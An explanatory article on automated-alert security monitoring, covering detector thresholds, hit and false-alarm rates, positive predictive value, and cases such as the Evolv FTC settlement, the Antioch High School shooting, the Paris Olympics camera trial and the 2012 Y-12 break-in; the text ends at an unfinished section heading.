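# Automated Alerts in Security Monitoring and When People Should Review the Raw Footage

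## How alert-based security monitoring works

In alert-based security monitoring, sensors and software examine people, bags or places, and a person looks mainly when the system sends an alert, a message that something may be a threat. The person who receives the alert is called the operator, and may watch camera views in a control room or inspect X-ray images at an airport. Nuclear plants, airports, border crossings and schools all use some form of alert-based monitoring, largely because cameras and scanners produce far more images than a site can pay people to look at. In the older practice, people watch raw footage, which is visible-light video as the camera recorded it, with no software selecting or marking what they see.

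### From the scene to the response

*Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a manual for sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a common sensor for detecting people who enter the fenced strip around a nuclear plant. A transmitter at one end of the strip sends a microwave signal to a receiver at the other, which also picks up reflections from the ground and nearby objects. The combined signal hardly changes when the strip is empty, and the circuitry compensates for slow changes in the weather. A moving body changes the signal quickly, and the sensor issues an alert when the change exceeds a set level, called the threshold.

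When the alert appears on a control room display, nobody yet knows what caused it. A rabbit, an aluminium can or the first seconds of hard rain can trigger one. The operator therefore carries out alarm assessment, which means checking the cause by camera or in person before anyone responds. The NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* lists cameras on the zone, officers in guard towers and officers who walk to the spot as ways to do this. It also recommends video capture that can instantly replay the moment the alarm tripped, because an intruder may have left the frame by the time the operator looks up. If the operator judges the alert to be real, guards respond.

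Bowen and colleagues count the middle step, assessment, as part of detection: "Detection without assessment is not considered detection." By their definition, a site can fail to detect an intruder even when the sensor works perfectly, because the operator dismissed the alert or never checked it.

An airport checkpoint follows the same steps, but a software score replaces the microwave signal. The industry calls the software an automated prohibited items detection system, or APIDS. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), from a Swiss research centre for security screening, covers ten companies that sell it. Developers train their deep-learning models on hundreds or thousands of X-ray images for each type of item. When the model detects a possible weapon, a coloured box appears around it on the screen, usually within a few seconds. The model also calculates a confidence score, but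 few vendors show it by default. The operator therefore sees only a box or no box, so an object that scored just under the threshold looks the same as one that scored zero.

### What the sensors measure

Each of these devices measures a physical quantity that tends to accompany danger, rather than danger itself. The quantity differs a good deal between devices.

According to NIST, the US standards institute, a walk-through metal detector generates a magnetic field and detects how nearby objects interact with it. The American standard for these machines, NIJ's *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (2003), therefore covers metal weapons and metal contraband. X-ray scanners measure how much radiation passes through a bag, which shows the density and outline of its contents. Computed tomography (CT) scanners use the same kind of information to build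 a three-dimensional image. According to CASRA, explosives-detection software relies mainly on an object's material, while automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS) also use its shape. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) describes these programs as still short of training images, especially of items that rarely appear in baggage, such as gun parts.

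Body scanners use millimetre waves, which are radio waves that pass through clothing and bounce off skin, metal and other dense material. The National Academies' *Airport Passenger Screening Using Millimeter Wave Machines* (2017) describes the model then in use at US airports. Two masts, each with about 200 pairs of antennas, swing around the passenger in about 1.3 seconds, and software searches the reflections for hidden objects. The operator's console then shows either a mark on a generic human figure or the word "OK". According to *Travel Tips* from TSA, the agency that runs US checkpoints, the software eliminates passenger-specific images. This protects passengers' privacy, but it also means the operator has no image to check for objects the software missed.

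Security systems around buildings use a wider range of sensors. Fence sensors detect strain or movement in the fence, active infrared sensors detect a broken beam, and passive infrared sensors detect the change in heat when a warm body crosses their view. Thermal cameras form images from heat, so they need no light. Video software analyzes ordinary camera images. The simplest kind, video motion detection, looks for changes between frames, and newer programs look for particular shapes, such as a person or a drawn gun.

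Visible-light video shows the scene around whatever set off an alarm, which a metal detector or fence cable can't do. After an alarm, the NRC expects guards to learn from the assessment how many intruders there are, where they are and what weapons they carry. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, a review of research on camera control rooms, report that operators distinguish ordinary from suspicious activity by considering the time and place, using earlier reports and talking to police in the field. A group of people may be unremarkable at midday but worth a closer look in the middle of the night. To the extent that intent is visible at all, it shows in how people move and what they do with their hands.

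Ordinary video shows only surfaces, so it can't reveal a weapon under a coat or inside a bag. It also needs light. In the dark, a lens has to open wide to gather enough, and Schreibers and colleagues point out that this shrinks the range of distances at which the picture is sharp. Digital systems compress video heavily before sending it, so even raw footage may lack small details. The quality of the image the operator sees is limited by the poorest of the scene, lens, sensor, transmission and screen.

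### Hits, misses and false alarms

A few measures recur throughout the research. The hit rate is the share of real threats that a detector or person reports. Unreported threats are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector or person reports as threats. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real threats.

A false alarm rate of 5% means that 5 of every 100 harmless people or bags set off an alert, not that 5% of the alerts are false. Where nearly everyone is harmless, most of the alerts can be false. Perimeter engineers use a different measure. Bowen and colleagues count nuisance alarms (alarms with no intrusion behind them) per period of time, presumably because a fence has no countable stream of harmless cases. They use the term "false alarm" only for nuisance alarms that the equipment itself produces. A checkpoint's false alarm rate therefore cannot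 be compared with a fence's nuisance alarm rate.

For an operator with an alert on the screen, the useful number is the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of alerts that are real threats. With p for prevalence, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

PPV = (p × H) / (p × H + (1 − p) × F)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are threats that trigger an alert. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also trigger one. Prevalence has a very strong effect on PPV. In a laboratory experiment on quality control, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of all products were faulty, and the better of two alarm systems had a PPV of 0.9. That corresponds to a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If the same system were used where only 1 case in 100 is a real one, with the same hit and false alarm rates,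 the formula would give a PPV of about 0.08.

Real threats in security work are, if anything, rarer than one in a hundred. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) puts the share of cabin-bag images with explosives at 1–2%, but these are all simulated explosives, from test images that software inserts into real X-rays and from covert tests with dummy devices. Without the tests, the share would be close to zero.

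### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory explains why hit rate and false alarm rate rise and fall together. Suppose software gives every bag a score. Bags with a weapon mostly score high and harmless bags mostly score low, but the two groups overlap because a long metal support inside a suitcase can look much like a knife. A threshold divides the high scores from the low ones. *Beyond detection rate*, in its primer on the theory, defines threats above the threshold as hits and threats below it as misses, while harmless cases above it are false alarms and those below it are correct rejections. Lowering the threshold catches more weapons but also flags more suitcase supports.

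Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well the detector can tell the two groups apart, regardless of where the threshold is set. In the simple version, both groups of scores form bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the detector is guessing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. It also notes that an observer can shift the threshold according to how serious a miss and a false alarm would be.

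A CASRA study with airport screeners illustrates the difference. One of its simulated explosives detectors had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, close to the equipment then in use. Another had rates of 60% and 5%. Both have a d′ of about 1.9, so they are in effect the same detector with the threshold in two places. Moving from the first threshold to the second cuts false alarms by three quarters but raises misses from 14 to 40 in every 100 threats. A third version, which represented switching the first detector on for only a quarter of the bags, had a hit rate of 21% and a false alarm rate of 5%, giving a d′ of about 0.8. It produced as many false alarms as the second detector but caught roughly a third as many threats.

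So a buyer learns very little from a vendor who quotes only a hit rate or only a false alarm rate. Overall accuracy is no better, because a detector that never issues an alert is right 99% of the time when 1 bag in 100 holds a threat. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, the journal paper on the same experiment, recommends describing a detector by d′ and PPV for this sort of reason.

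The theory doesn't determine which threshold to choose, because the choice depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are judged to be. According to CASRA, designers usually prefer to reduce misses and accept more false alarms. European rules also encourage this by requiring explosives detectors to reach a set hit rate. The resulting false alarm rate at the time was 6–20%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better technology can reduce both by increasing sensitivity. Some newer machines already achieved hit rates above 80% with false alarm rates below 10%.

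### Four ways to divide the work

People who run a site with a detector still have to decide who looks at what. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, reasoning that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In security work, there are roughly four options.

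In the oldest arrangement, people watch everything and get no alerts. Guards who patrol by camera work this way, as do screeners who look at every X-ray image without software assistance.

In the second approach, people still look at everything, and alerts are an aid. Frankfurt Airport runs APIDS on more than 50 CT scanners. *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, from the airport's operator, Fraport, says the software helps staff evaluate the images. The staff make the final decisions. If the software fails to flag a knife, a trained person is still looking at the image that shows it.

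In the third arrangement, alert-only monitoring, operators look at footage or images only after an alert. Much perimeter security has long worked this way, and current body scanners do too. Future Travel Experience's *Frankfurt Airport’s new T3 equipped with advanced AI-powered security lanes* (2026) reports that image analysis on the body scanners at Frankfurt's new terminal is almost entirely automated, and staff check only the areas of the body that set off the alarm.

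Cabin baggage screening is moving the same way. In April, Bielby (2026) reported in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that the company's software had European approval for "alarm-only screening workflows". *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening*, an announcement in World Border Congress, describes the benefit as letting operators bypass routine image review. As of 28 July, the European Civil Aviation Conference's public list of certified systems (ECAC, 2026) named two software developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection. The list gives hardware and algorithm versions for each, but no hit rates or false alarm rates.

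Last, the software can decide alone, and the effect of an error depends on which decision it makes. ICAO's *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* (2025), from the United Nations aviation agency, gives the example of hold baggage, where explosives detection systems clear some bags without any screener seeing the image. If a system clears a bag that contains explosives, nobody has a chance to catch the mistake. At many cabin checkpoints, a bag that sets off the explosives alarm automatically goes to a hand search, whatever the screener thinks of it. A false alarm there causes a delay of a few minutes. CASRA still wants screeners to keep inspecting the images, because the machines miss some bombs that a person can see.

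This second kind of automatic decision has done well in tests. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared it with unaided screening and with alerts as an aid, using working screeners from two international airports. Screeners and software together detected the most when the software's decision was automatic, though false alarms rose slightly. Alerts that screeners could overrule helped less. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well without help, and the software improved their results only on bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job improved on both. The result supports preventing operators from dismissing alerts, which is different from no longer showing them the bags that raised none.

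### An invented site for the arithmetic

Real sites rarely publish their error rates, and no site can know how many weapons passed through undetected, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a building has 100,000 entries a month, 10 of which involve a weapon, and a detector at the door with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The detector's rates are not far from what the industry reports. The vendors who answered CASRA mostly gave hit rates above 80%, often above 90%, and false alarm rates that averaged under 5%, though each had tested on its own set of items. The 10 weapons are a guess, probably a high one for an office or a school.

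## What automated detectors fail to flag

The detector at the invented site has a hit rate of 80%, so it flags 8 of the 10 weapons that come through the door each month and misses 2. It also flags about 5,000 harmless entries. The 2 missed weapons are among the roughly 95,000 entries with no alert, so about 1 in 47,500 unflagged entries involves a weapon.

This is less reassuring than it looks. With no detector at all, an entry carries a weapon once in 10,000, so the absence of an alert makes a weapon only 4.75 times less likely. In the notation used for PPV, the chance that an unflagged case is a threat is

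P(threat | no alert) = p × (1 − H) / (p × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × (1 − F))

When threats are rare, this is very nearly p multiplied by (1 − H) / (1 − F). That fraction is 0.2 / 0.95 here, or about 0.21. The figure of 1 in 47,500 is therefore low mainly because p is low, and in this example p is a guess.

The calculation also assumes that every weapon comes within range of a working detector designed to find weapons. In practice, threats go unflagged for four reasons: the threat is in a place no sensor monitors, it is of a kind the detector was not built to find, the detector registers it but scores it below the threshold, or the equipment has failed without anyone noticing. The operator gets no alert in any of these cases, but each needs a different remedy. A vendor's hit rate normally accounts only for threats that score below the threshold, because vendors test working machines on the items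 those machines are supposed to find.

### Scores below the threshold

The invented detector has a d′ of about 2.49, since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. If the site changes only the threshold, d′ stays the same, and the false alarm rate F determines the hit rate H through z(H) = 2.49 + z(F).

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | False alerts per month | Weapons missed per month | One weapon per this many unflagged entries |
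|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 1,000 | 4.4 | 22,700 |
| 5% | 80% | 5,000 | 2 | 47,500 |
| 20% | 95% | 20,000 | 0.5 | 160,000 |

As the hit rate rises, each additional weapon caught brings many more false alerts. Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches about 2.4 more weapons a month, with about 1,700 extra false alerts for each. Raising it from 5% to 20% catches another 1.5 a month, with 10,000 extra false alerts for each. Real scores rarely form two bell curves of equal width, so a real site would get different numbers but face the same kind of trade-off.

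One American school made this trade after a stabbing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Evolv Technologies, whose walk-through Express scanners were in over 800 schools. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry, according to a separate statement by FTC commissioner Ferguson. According to the FTC's complaint, a scanner failed in October 2022 to detect a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, which amounts to lowering the threshold, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors* adds that this was double the earlier rate, so the scanner had missed the knife at a setting that already had a false alarm rate of about 25%.

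In 2023 Evolv offered customers a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. It told them that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that customers might need more staff. According to the FTC, Evolv had promised in its marketing to cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

Evolv settled these allegations without a trial. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), docketed on 5 December 2024, prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can detect and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". Even if the technology is effective in general, a school choosing a setting needs to know how many weapons the scanner misses at that setting.

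### Published hit rates

Hit rates are better documented for explosives detectors in cabin baggage screening. The British Department for Transport's *Advanced cabin baggage detection systems* sorts these machines into three standards, C1 to C3. For C2, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) give hit rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. In their experiment with airport screeners, they simulated a detector with a 75% hit rate and a 7% false alarm rate, which they considered very realistic.

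A machine at the bottom of both ranges (75% detection, 6% false alarms) has a d′ of about 2.2, and one at the top of both (90% detection, 20% false alarms) has a d′ of about 2.1. Much of the published spread could therefore come from where manufacturers set the threshold rather than from differences between the machines. A C2 machine misses about 10 to 25 of every 100 explosives.

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that European rules let passengers leave laptops in their bags at checkpoints with C2 machines. This speeds up the queue, which gives airports good reason to buy the machines. But laptops left in bags also clutter the image, so screeners are less able to make up for what the detector misses.

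C2 is an older standard. The newer figures that vendors gave CASRA are for software that detects guns and knives. Vendors reported slightly higher hit rates for guns than for knives, and false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%. Some vendors disclosed no figures. Each vendor used its own test items, so a vendor that tested with easy items can report a 95% hit rate even if its software would find fewer weapons in the same bags than a competitor's software with a reported rate of 85%.

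The size of the test matters too. *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation* distinguishes the alarm rate observed in a test from the detector's underlying probability of detection, which may be higher or lower. The paper recommends the Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for trials with a yes-or-no outcome. With this method, a detector that flags 18 of 20 test items has an observed rate of 90% and a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. If it flags 180 of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 94%. A buyer who is quoted a 90% detection rate should ask how many items the testers used and which ones they chose.

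### Threats the detector was not built for

A detector's hit rate applies only to the kinds of threat it was tested on. Explosives detectors, for example, are not designed to find guns or knives. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the simulated explosives detector correctly marked three quarters of the bombs, but any frame it put on a bag containing a gun or knife was in the wrong place.

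This matters most under alert-only monitoring, where operators can effectively find only items in the software's categories. CASRA found that essentially all the products it surveyed covered guns, knives and other sharp objects, but only some covered items such as hand grenades or large electronics.

Detectors can also miss a kind of threat because of a setting that made sense for their original job. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace, described such a setting in 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon had drifted over North America. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters that radars filter information by speed. DefenseScoop reported that he called the settings "velocity gates" and said they remove low-speed clutter. Because balloons also move slowly, the settings remove them too.

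Lieutenant General Pelletier of NORAD told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that NORAD had set up its sensors to detect long-range aircraft and had also worked on cruise missiles. After the balloon, NORAD reviewed its data and lowered the filter so that slower objects with a smaller radar signature would appear. Pelletier acknowledged that this would produce more false contacts, since radar can pick up birds and possibly even dust in the wind. He thought the change had probably made it possible to detect the other objects found over the following weeks. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) is more cautious, stating that closer scrutiny "may at least partly explain the increase".

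The number of detections rose at least partly because NORAD had changed a setting, whether or not more objects were flying. Balloons had also come before 2023, and VanHerck acknowledged that intelligence agencies, not NORAD, had detected them. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted him as saying, "I will tell you that we did not detect those threats." While the old filter was in place, a display that showed no slow objects was very poor evidence that there were none.

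The speed filter differs a little from the threshold at the invented site. Lowering that threshold brings in weaker evidence of the same thing, while the radar filter excluded slow objects however clearly the radar detected them. The remedies were similar, though, and both increased false alarms.

### Threats outside coverage

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire with a pistol in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. The school had Omnilert camera software that was supposed to detect drawn guns, but it issued no alert for his pistol.

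The school district agreed to a two-year, $1 million contract in 2023 and had the software running in all its schools by February 2024. According to the company's account in Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, the software detects a gun less than a second after it becomes visible on camera and sends a picture and a short video to a person, who confirms that the threat is real. The company says an emergency response usually starts within 20 seconds of the detection.

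The district and the company explained the failure differently. The day after the shooting, district spokesman Sean Braisted said that the shooter had been too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said in Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* that the weapon "was not visible" and that this was not a case of the software failing to recognize a gun. After an injured student had sued Omnilert, the company told WPLN News in a fuller statement that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, the company said, and it pointed at a different part of the room.

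These explanations are easy to confuse because both involve where the shooter stood. If he was in a camera's view but too far away, the gun would have taken up very few pixels and presumably scored too low, so better cameras or a lower threshold might have helped. If the only camera with the software faced elsewhere, changing the threshold would have made no difference, and the remedy would be more coverage. The district has since added the software to more cameras, which would help in either case, and has also brought in Evolv scanners.

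After the shooting, the software issued alerts when police officers entered with their guns drawn, including one from the cafeteria camera. Omnilert takes this as proof that the system was fully functional. The cafeteria alert is good evidence against a broken camera or a dead connection, and it shows that the software could recognize some guns in that room. It doesn't settle whether distance or direction caused the earlier miss, because the officers may have been both closer to the camera and in front of it.

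Omnilert also argued that a person watching the cafeteria camera could not have seen the gun either. If the camera pointed the wrong way, that is right, and watching its raw footage would not have helped. But the argument does not cover what the other three quarters of the cameras showed. The company says most schools check their ordinary security cameras only after an emergency.

It is also doubtful that an alert in the cafeteria could have done much. The Metro Nashville Police Department's *Antioch High School Shooting Case Investigative Update* records that the shooter fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering. Omnilert allows about that long for starting a response. An alert would have had to come earlier to prevent the first shots, but the company believes he kept the pistol hidden until then.

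The invented site shows how much the meaning of "no alert" depends on coverage. Suppose its detector covers doors that carry only a quarter of the traffic, and that weapons are spread evenly over all the doors. The hit rate for the whole building drops from 80% to 20%, and about 1 in 12,300 unflagged entries now involves a weapon. The rate would be 1 in 10,000 with no detector at all, and it is still 1 in 10,000 at the doors without one. Even with an accurate hit rate from the manufacturer, an operator who doesn't know which doors have a detector can't tell whether the chance of a weapon in an unflagged entry is 1 in 47,500 or 1 in 10,000.

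### Camera software at the 2024 Olympics

France tested camera software on a much larger scale around the 2024 Olympics. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyze live security video at large sporting and cultural events, and it set up a committee to judge the results. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025) covers the software's use by the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The software appeals to SNCF because the railway has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them.

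The law prohibited facial recognition and kept people in charge of every decision. The software could only flag eight types of event, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. Operators therefore had to check the image and decide what to do. When an alert led an SNCF operator to a person in a closed tunnel, the offence report named the operator who had seen it live and didn't mention the software. Alerts gave the type of event but didn't mark it in the picture. RATP would have liked a mark, but SNCF preferred not to have one so that its staff would analyze the image themselves.

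Results varied enormously with the type of event. RATP's figures for the Olympics were:

| Type of event | Alerts | False alerts | Alerts of operational use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a closed area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 |
| Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 |
| Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 |

The percentages are shares of alerts, not false alarm rates. They make the software look slightly better than it is, because a maintenance worker on the tracks counts as a correct detection. SNCF found the same pattern over 56 days of use, when about a quarter of its intrusion alerts and two thirds of its abandoned-object alerts were false. During the Olympics, it received 270 alerts for abandoned objects. Of the 102 that were technically correct, 81 were for cleaning equipment.

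The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics. At the Paralympics, they counted 42 false alerts out of 401 for crowd density and none out of 21 for people or vehicles going the wrong way. The software was poor at detecting fires and falls. It mistook headlights and illuminated signs for fires, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls after the initial tests because the software confused people with objects of a similar size.

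Only Cannes tried to detect firearms. Wintics, which supplied the other three users, had decided that its software was not good enough at this and left the function out, so its system was not designed to flag a drawn gun. At the Cannes film festival in May, the other supplier's software missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying and raised many false alerts over ordinary arm movements. By the Christmas market it had improved, partly because the cameras were lower, and it detected soldiers' weapons. Across all the events in Cannes, one alert led officers to check in person, and they found a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

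None of this gives a hit rate, because counting missed events requires someone to watch all the video and compare it with the alerts. The committee found that users had rarely had the means to do so. The committee had asked several times for checks on a sample, but only some users made any, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to stage a few events, such as leaving a bag behind, to see whether the software responded. The police made one small check at the committee's request, after the software flagged two police patrols that entered a closed zone at the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. They found that the software had missed no others that day.

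SNCF reviewed its incident reports and found that the software had missed no event of the relevant type on the cameras and dates in the trial. But there was trouble with crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, and SNCF found that none of the cameras it had set up for crowd density could have detected it, given their field of view. The usual definition of a missed event excludes this incident, though passengers caught in the crowd would probably count it.

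Users also chose thresholds that kept the number of alerts low. For crowd density, they often required more than ten people at more than five per square metre, and the committee says this is why there were no density alerts at the Cannes festival. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it got no alerts of that type during the Olympics. Its only earlier one came from a Taylor Swift concert. High thresholds save operators a lot of pointless checking, but there is no count of missed events, so nobody can say how much detection the users gave up in return.

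Few of the alerts prompted anyone to act, partly because so many police officers were already there. The French Sénat concluded in its own review that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or abandoning the software. That conclusion seems right, particularly for missed events.

### Equipment that fails unnoticed

The French trial also had several ordinary technical faults. A knock or maintenance work can move a camera so that it no longer covers the zone drawn for it on the screen. The software then raises false alerts in some places and misses events in others until staff recalibrate it. Cameras on a 4G connection sometimes could not send enough images per second for the software to work properly. Staff had calibrated the system in fine weather, and they had to switch some cameras off for a time when it rained heavily at the start of the Olympics. During a marathon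 in Cannes, the algorithm for detecting movement in the wrong direction worked in reverse, and the supplier did not fix it until after the race.

Some of these faults are easy to spot, such as an algorithm that raises an alert for every runner in a marathon. A weak data link is harder to notice, because the operator may still have a usable picture while the software receives too few frames to detect anything.

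A high false alarm rate makes a failed detector easier to notice. The hypothetical detector produces about 165 false alerts a day, so a whole morning without one would be a good reason to check that it is still running. This works only for a complete breakdown, since alerts from the other doors would hide the failure of a single unit. It also doesn't work for a detector that rarely sends alerts. Software that looks for drawn guns in a school might run for months with nothing to report, so staff couldn't tell from the lack of alerts whether it had lost its connection.

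## False alarms and the video check that should follow an alert

In a month, the detector at the invented site issues alerts for 8 of the 10 weapons and for about 5,000 harmless entries. The formula for positive predictive value gives

PPV = 8 / (8 + 4,999.5) ≈ 0.0016

so one alert in 626 is real. The alerts are still informative. A weapon comes through the door once in 10,000 entries, and an alert makes one 16 times more likely. But an operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99.8% of the time.

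Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. With a false alarm rate of 1%, about one alert in 180 is real, but the site misses more than twice as many weapons. With a false alarm rate of 20%, about one alert in 2,100 is real. For half the alerts to be real at the present hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or one false alert per 12,500 harmless entries. Where weapons are this rare, nearly any detector will send mostly false alerts, and someone has to sort through them.

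### Why operators discount alerts

If an operator at the site handles 50 alerts a shift, a real one comes up every 12 or 13 shifts on average. A new operator has about a 45% chance of getting through the first two working weeks, or 500 alerts, without handling a real one.

After many false alerts, operators can reasonably conclude that the next one is probably false too. But their experience teaches them a lot about the effort wasted on false alerts and almost nothing about the risk of dismissing real ones. An operator who investigates a false alert can see within minutes that the effort was wasted. When an operator dismisses a real one, usually nothing happens, because presumably most people who carry a weapon into a building don't use it there.

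Researchers call the result the cry-wolf effect and measure it through compliance, which is how often operators act on an alert. Low compliance can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive setting. At the invented site, lowering the threshold until the false alarm rate reaches 20% raises the number of flagged weapons from 8 to 9.5 a month. If operators acted on every real alert before the change but dismissed 16% of them afterward, they would still act on only about 8 a month.

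False alarms sometimes lead an institution to stop using a detector. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a system designed to detect concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector after it keeps mistaking everyday* (2026), the system had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the school switched it off. CurvePoint, the developer, says Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment.

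### Screeners who overruled correct alarms

The best measurements of compliance in security work come from the CASRA experiment with three simulated explosives detectors. David Huegli and his colleagues gave 122 airport screeners two-angle X-ray images of cabin bags and asked them to find guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. Red frames marked areas that might contain explosives. The screeners could accept a frame and send the bag to be searched, or overrule it and let the bag through.

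| Simulated detector | PPV | Share of alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate 86%, false alarm rate 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Hit rate 21%, false alarm rate 5% | 0.3 | 32% |
| Hit rate 60%, false alarm rate 5% | 0.5 | 48% |

How often screeners acted on alarms depended closely on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and had little to do with how good the detector was. One detector was much more sensitive than the other, yet screeners acted on about the same share of alarms from each.

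Screeners acted on correct alarms more often than on false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. They also cleared most of the false alarms, so the first detector led to hardly any more unnecessary searches than the other two, which helps an airport with a queue.

The harm came from missing the threats that screeners found hardest to recognize. Trained screeners know to look for a complete bomb's power source, trigger and detonator, joined by wires, and they found 79–88% of complete bombs even when the detector flagged only 21%. A bare explosive has none of those parts and often looks like a harmless organic mass, so screeners need the most help with it. Of every 100 bare explosives, the first detector correctly flagged about 86, but screeners ignored about half of those alarms and let about 43 of the flagged items through, while the detector alone would have missed 14 of the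 100.

These were working screeners, but the test was easier than their job because explosives were more common. Judging by the hit rates, false alarm rates and PPVs, roughly one bag in twelve contained them. At a real checkpoint, where the share is 1–2%, the first detector would have a PPV of only 4–8%. If compliance kept falling with PPV, screeners at work would overrule far more alarms than they did in the experiment. Compliance may not fall that far, because a screener who misses a covert test is presumably told, and a real bomb matters more than a simulated one. The trend is still worrying, and most security detectors have a PPV well below 0.3.

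### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, three trespassers cut through three surrounding fences and defaced the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how the guards responded to the alarms.

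The alarms worked, and the guards knew immediately that several had gone off. An officer posted inside the building, right beside the point of entry, checked the zone with a camera that could turn and zoom. Two of the trespassers had already come through the outermost fence, and the camera showed them cutting the next one. The officer did not notice them, a common failing in people who watch video. Meanwhile, another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or the viewing glass.

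The officer was not supposed to use a movable camera to check the alarm. Site rules called for fixed cameras with fixed lenses, at least partly because an intruder can watch a movable camera turn and stay out of its view. But the fixed camera covering this stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 ranked its cameras as "security significant" rather than critical, so repairs could wait. Guards did not get a list of broken equipment at the start of a shift, and they told the inquiry they often found a fault only when they tried to check an alarm.

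A feature on another device had stopped working, and nobody knew when. Staff had tested the device only by confirming that it was sending a signal. The inquiry concluded that guards would probably have detected the trespassers as soon as they entered the fenced zone if the feature had been working.

Officers heard the trespassers beating on the building's wall with a hammer but assumed the noise came from maintenance workers, who they said often turned up in the dark without warning. The first officer to drive to the scene stayed in the vehicle for a while to take a phone call from a supervisor. He said later that he noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to him and surrendered. Bowen and colleagues define detection to include assessment, so by their definition Y-12 did not detect the intruders until they surrendered.

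There is little direct evidence that false alarms caused these failures, although an officer who silences an alarm without looking does seem like someone who has heard too many. One senior official at headquarters told the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General that false alarms may have contributed to complacency, along with the overuse of stopgaps such as sending an officer to look wherever a device was broken. The inquiry found many other causes, including poor maintenance, a misunderstood rule about cameras, and two contractors who split responsibility for the equipment and the guards.

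There is better evidence that false alarms were a burden at the site. Y-12 was replacing its alarm system at the time, a project that cost more than $50 million and finished in 2013. To save money, it kept the old sensors and wiring cabinets. The new system was more sensitive, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when it came into use, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). The site took steps to reduce them after the break-in, but between May 2012 and July 2014 they still made up more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled in an average month. Operators told the auditors that the constant interruptions made them less efficient.

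The 35% figure includes only alarms with no legitimate activity behind them. At a site with thousands of doors and cabinets, most of the other alarms were presumably caused by staff going about their work rather than by intruders, so the PPV for intruders must have been close to zero.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

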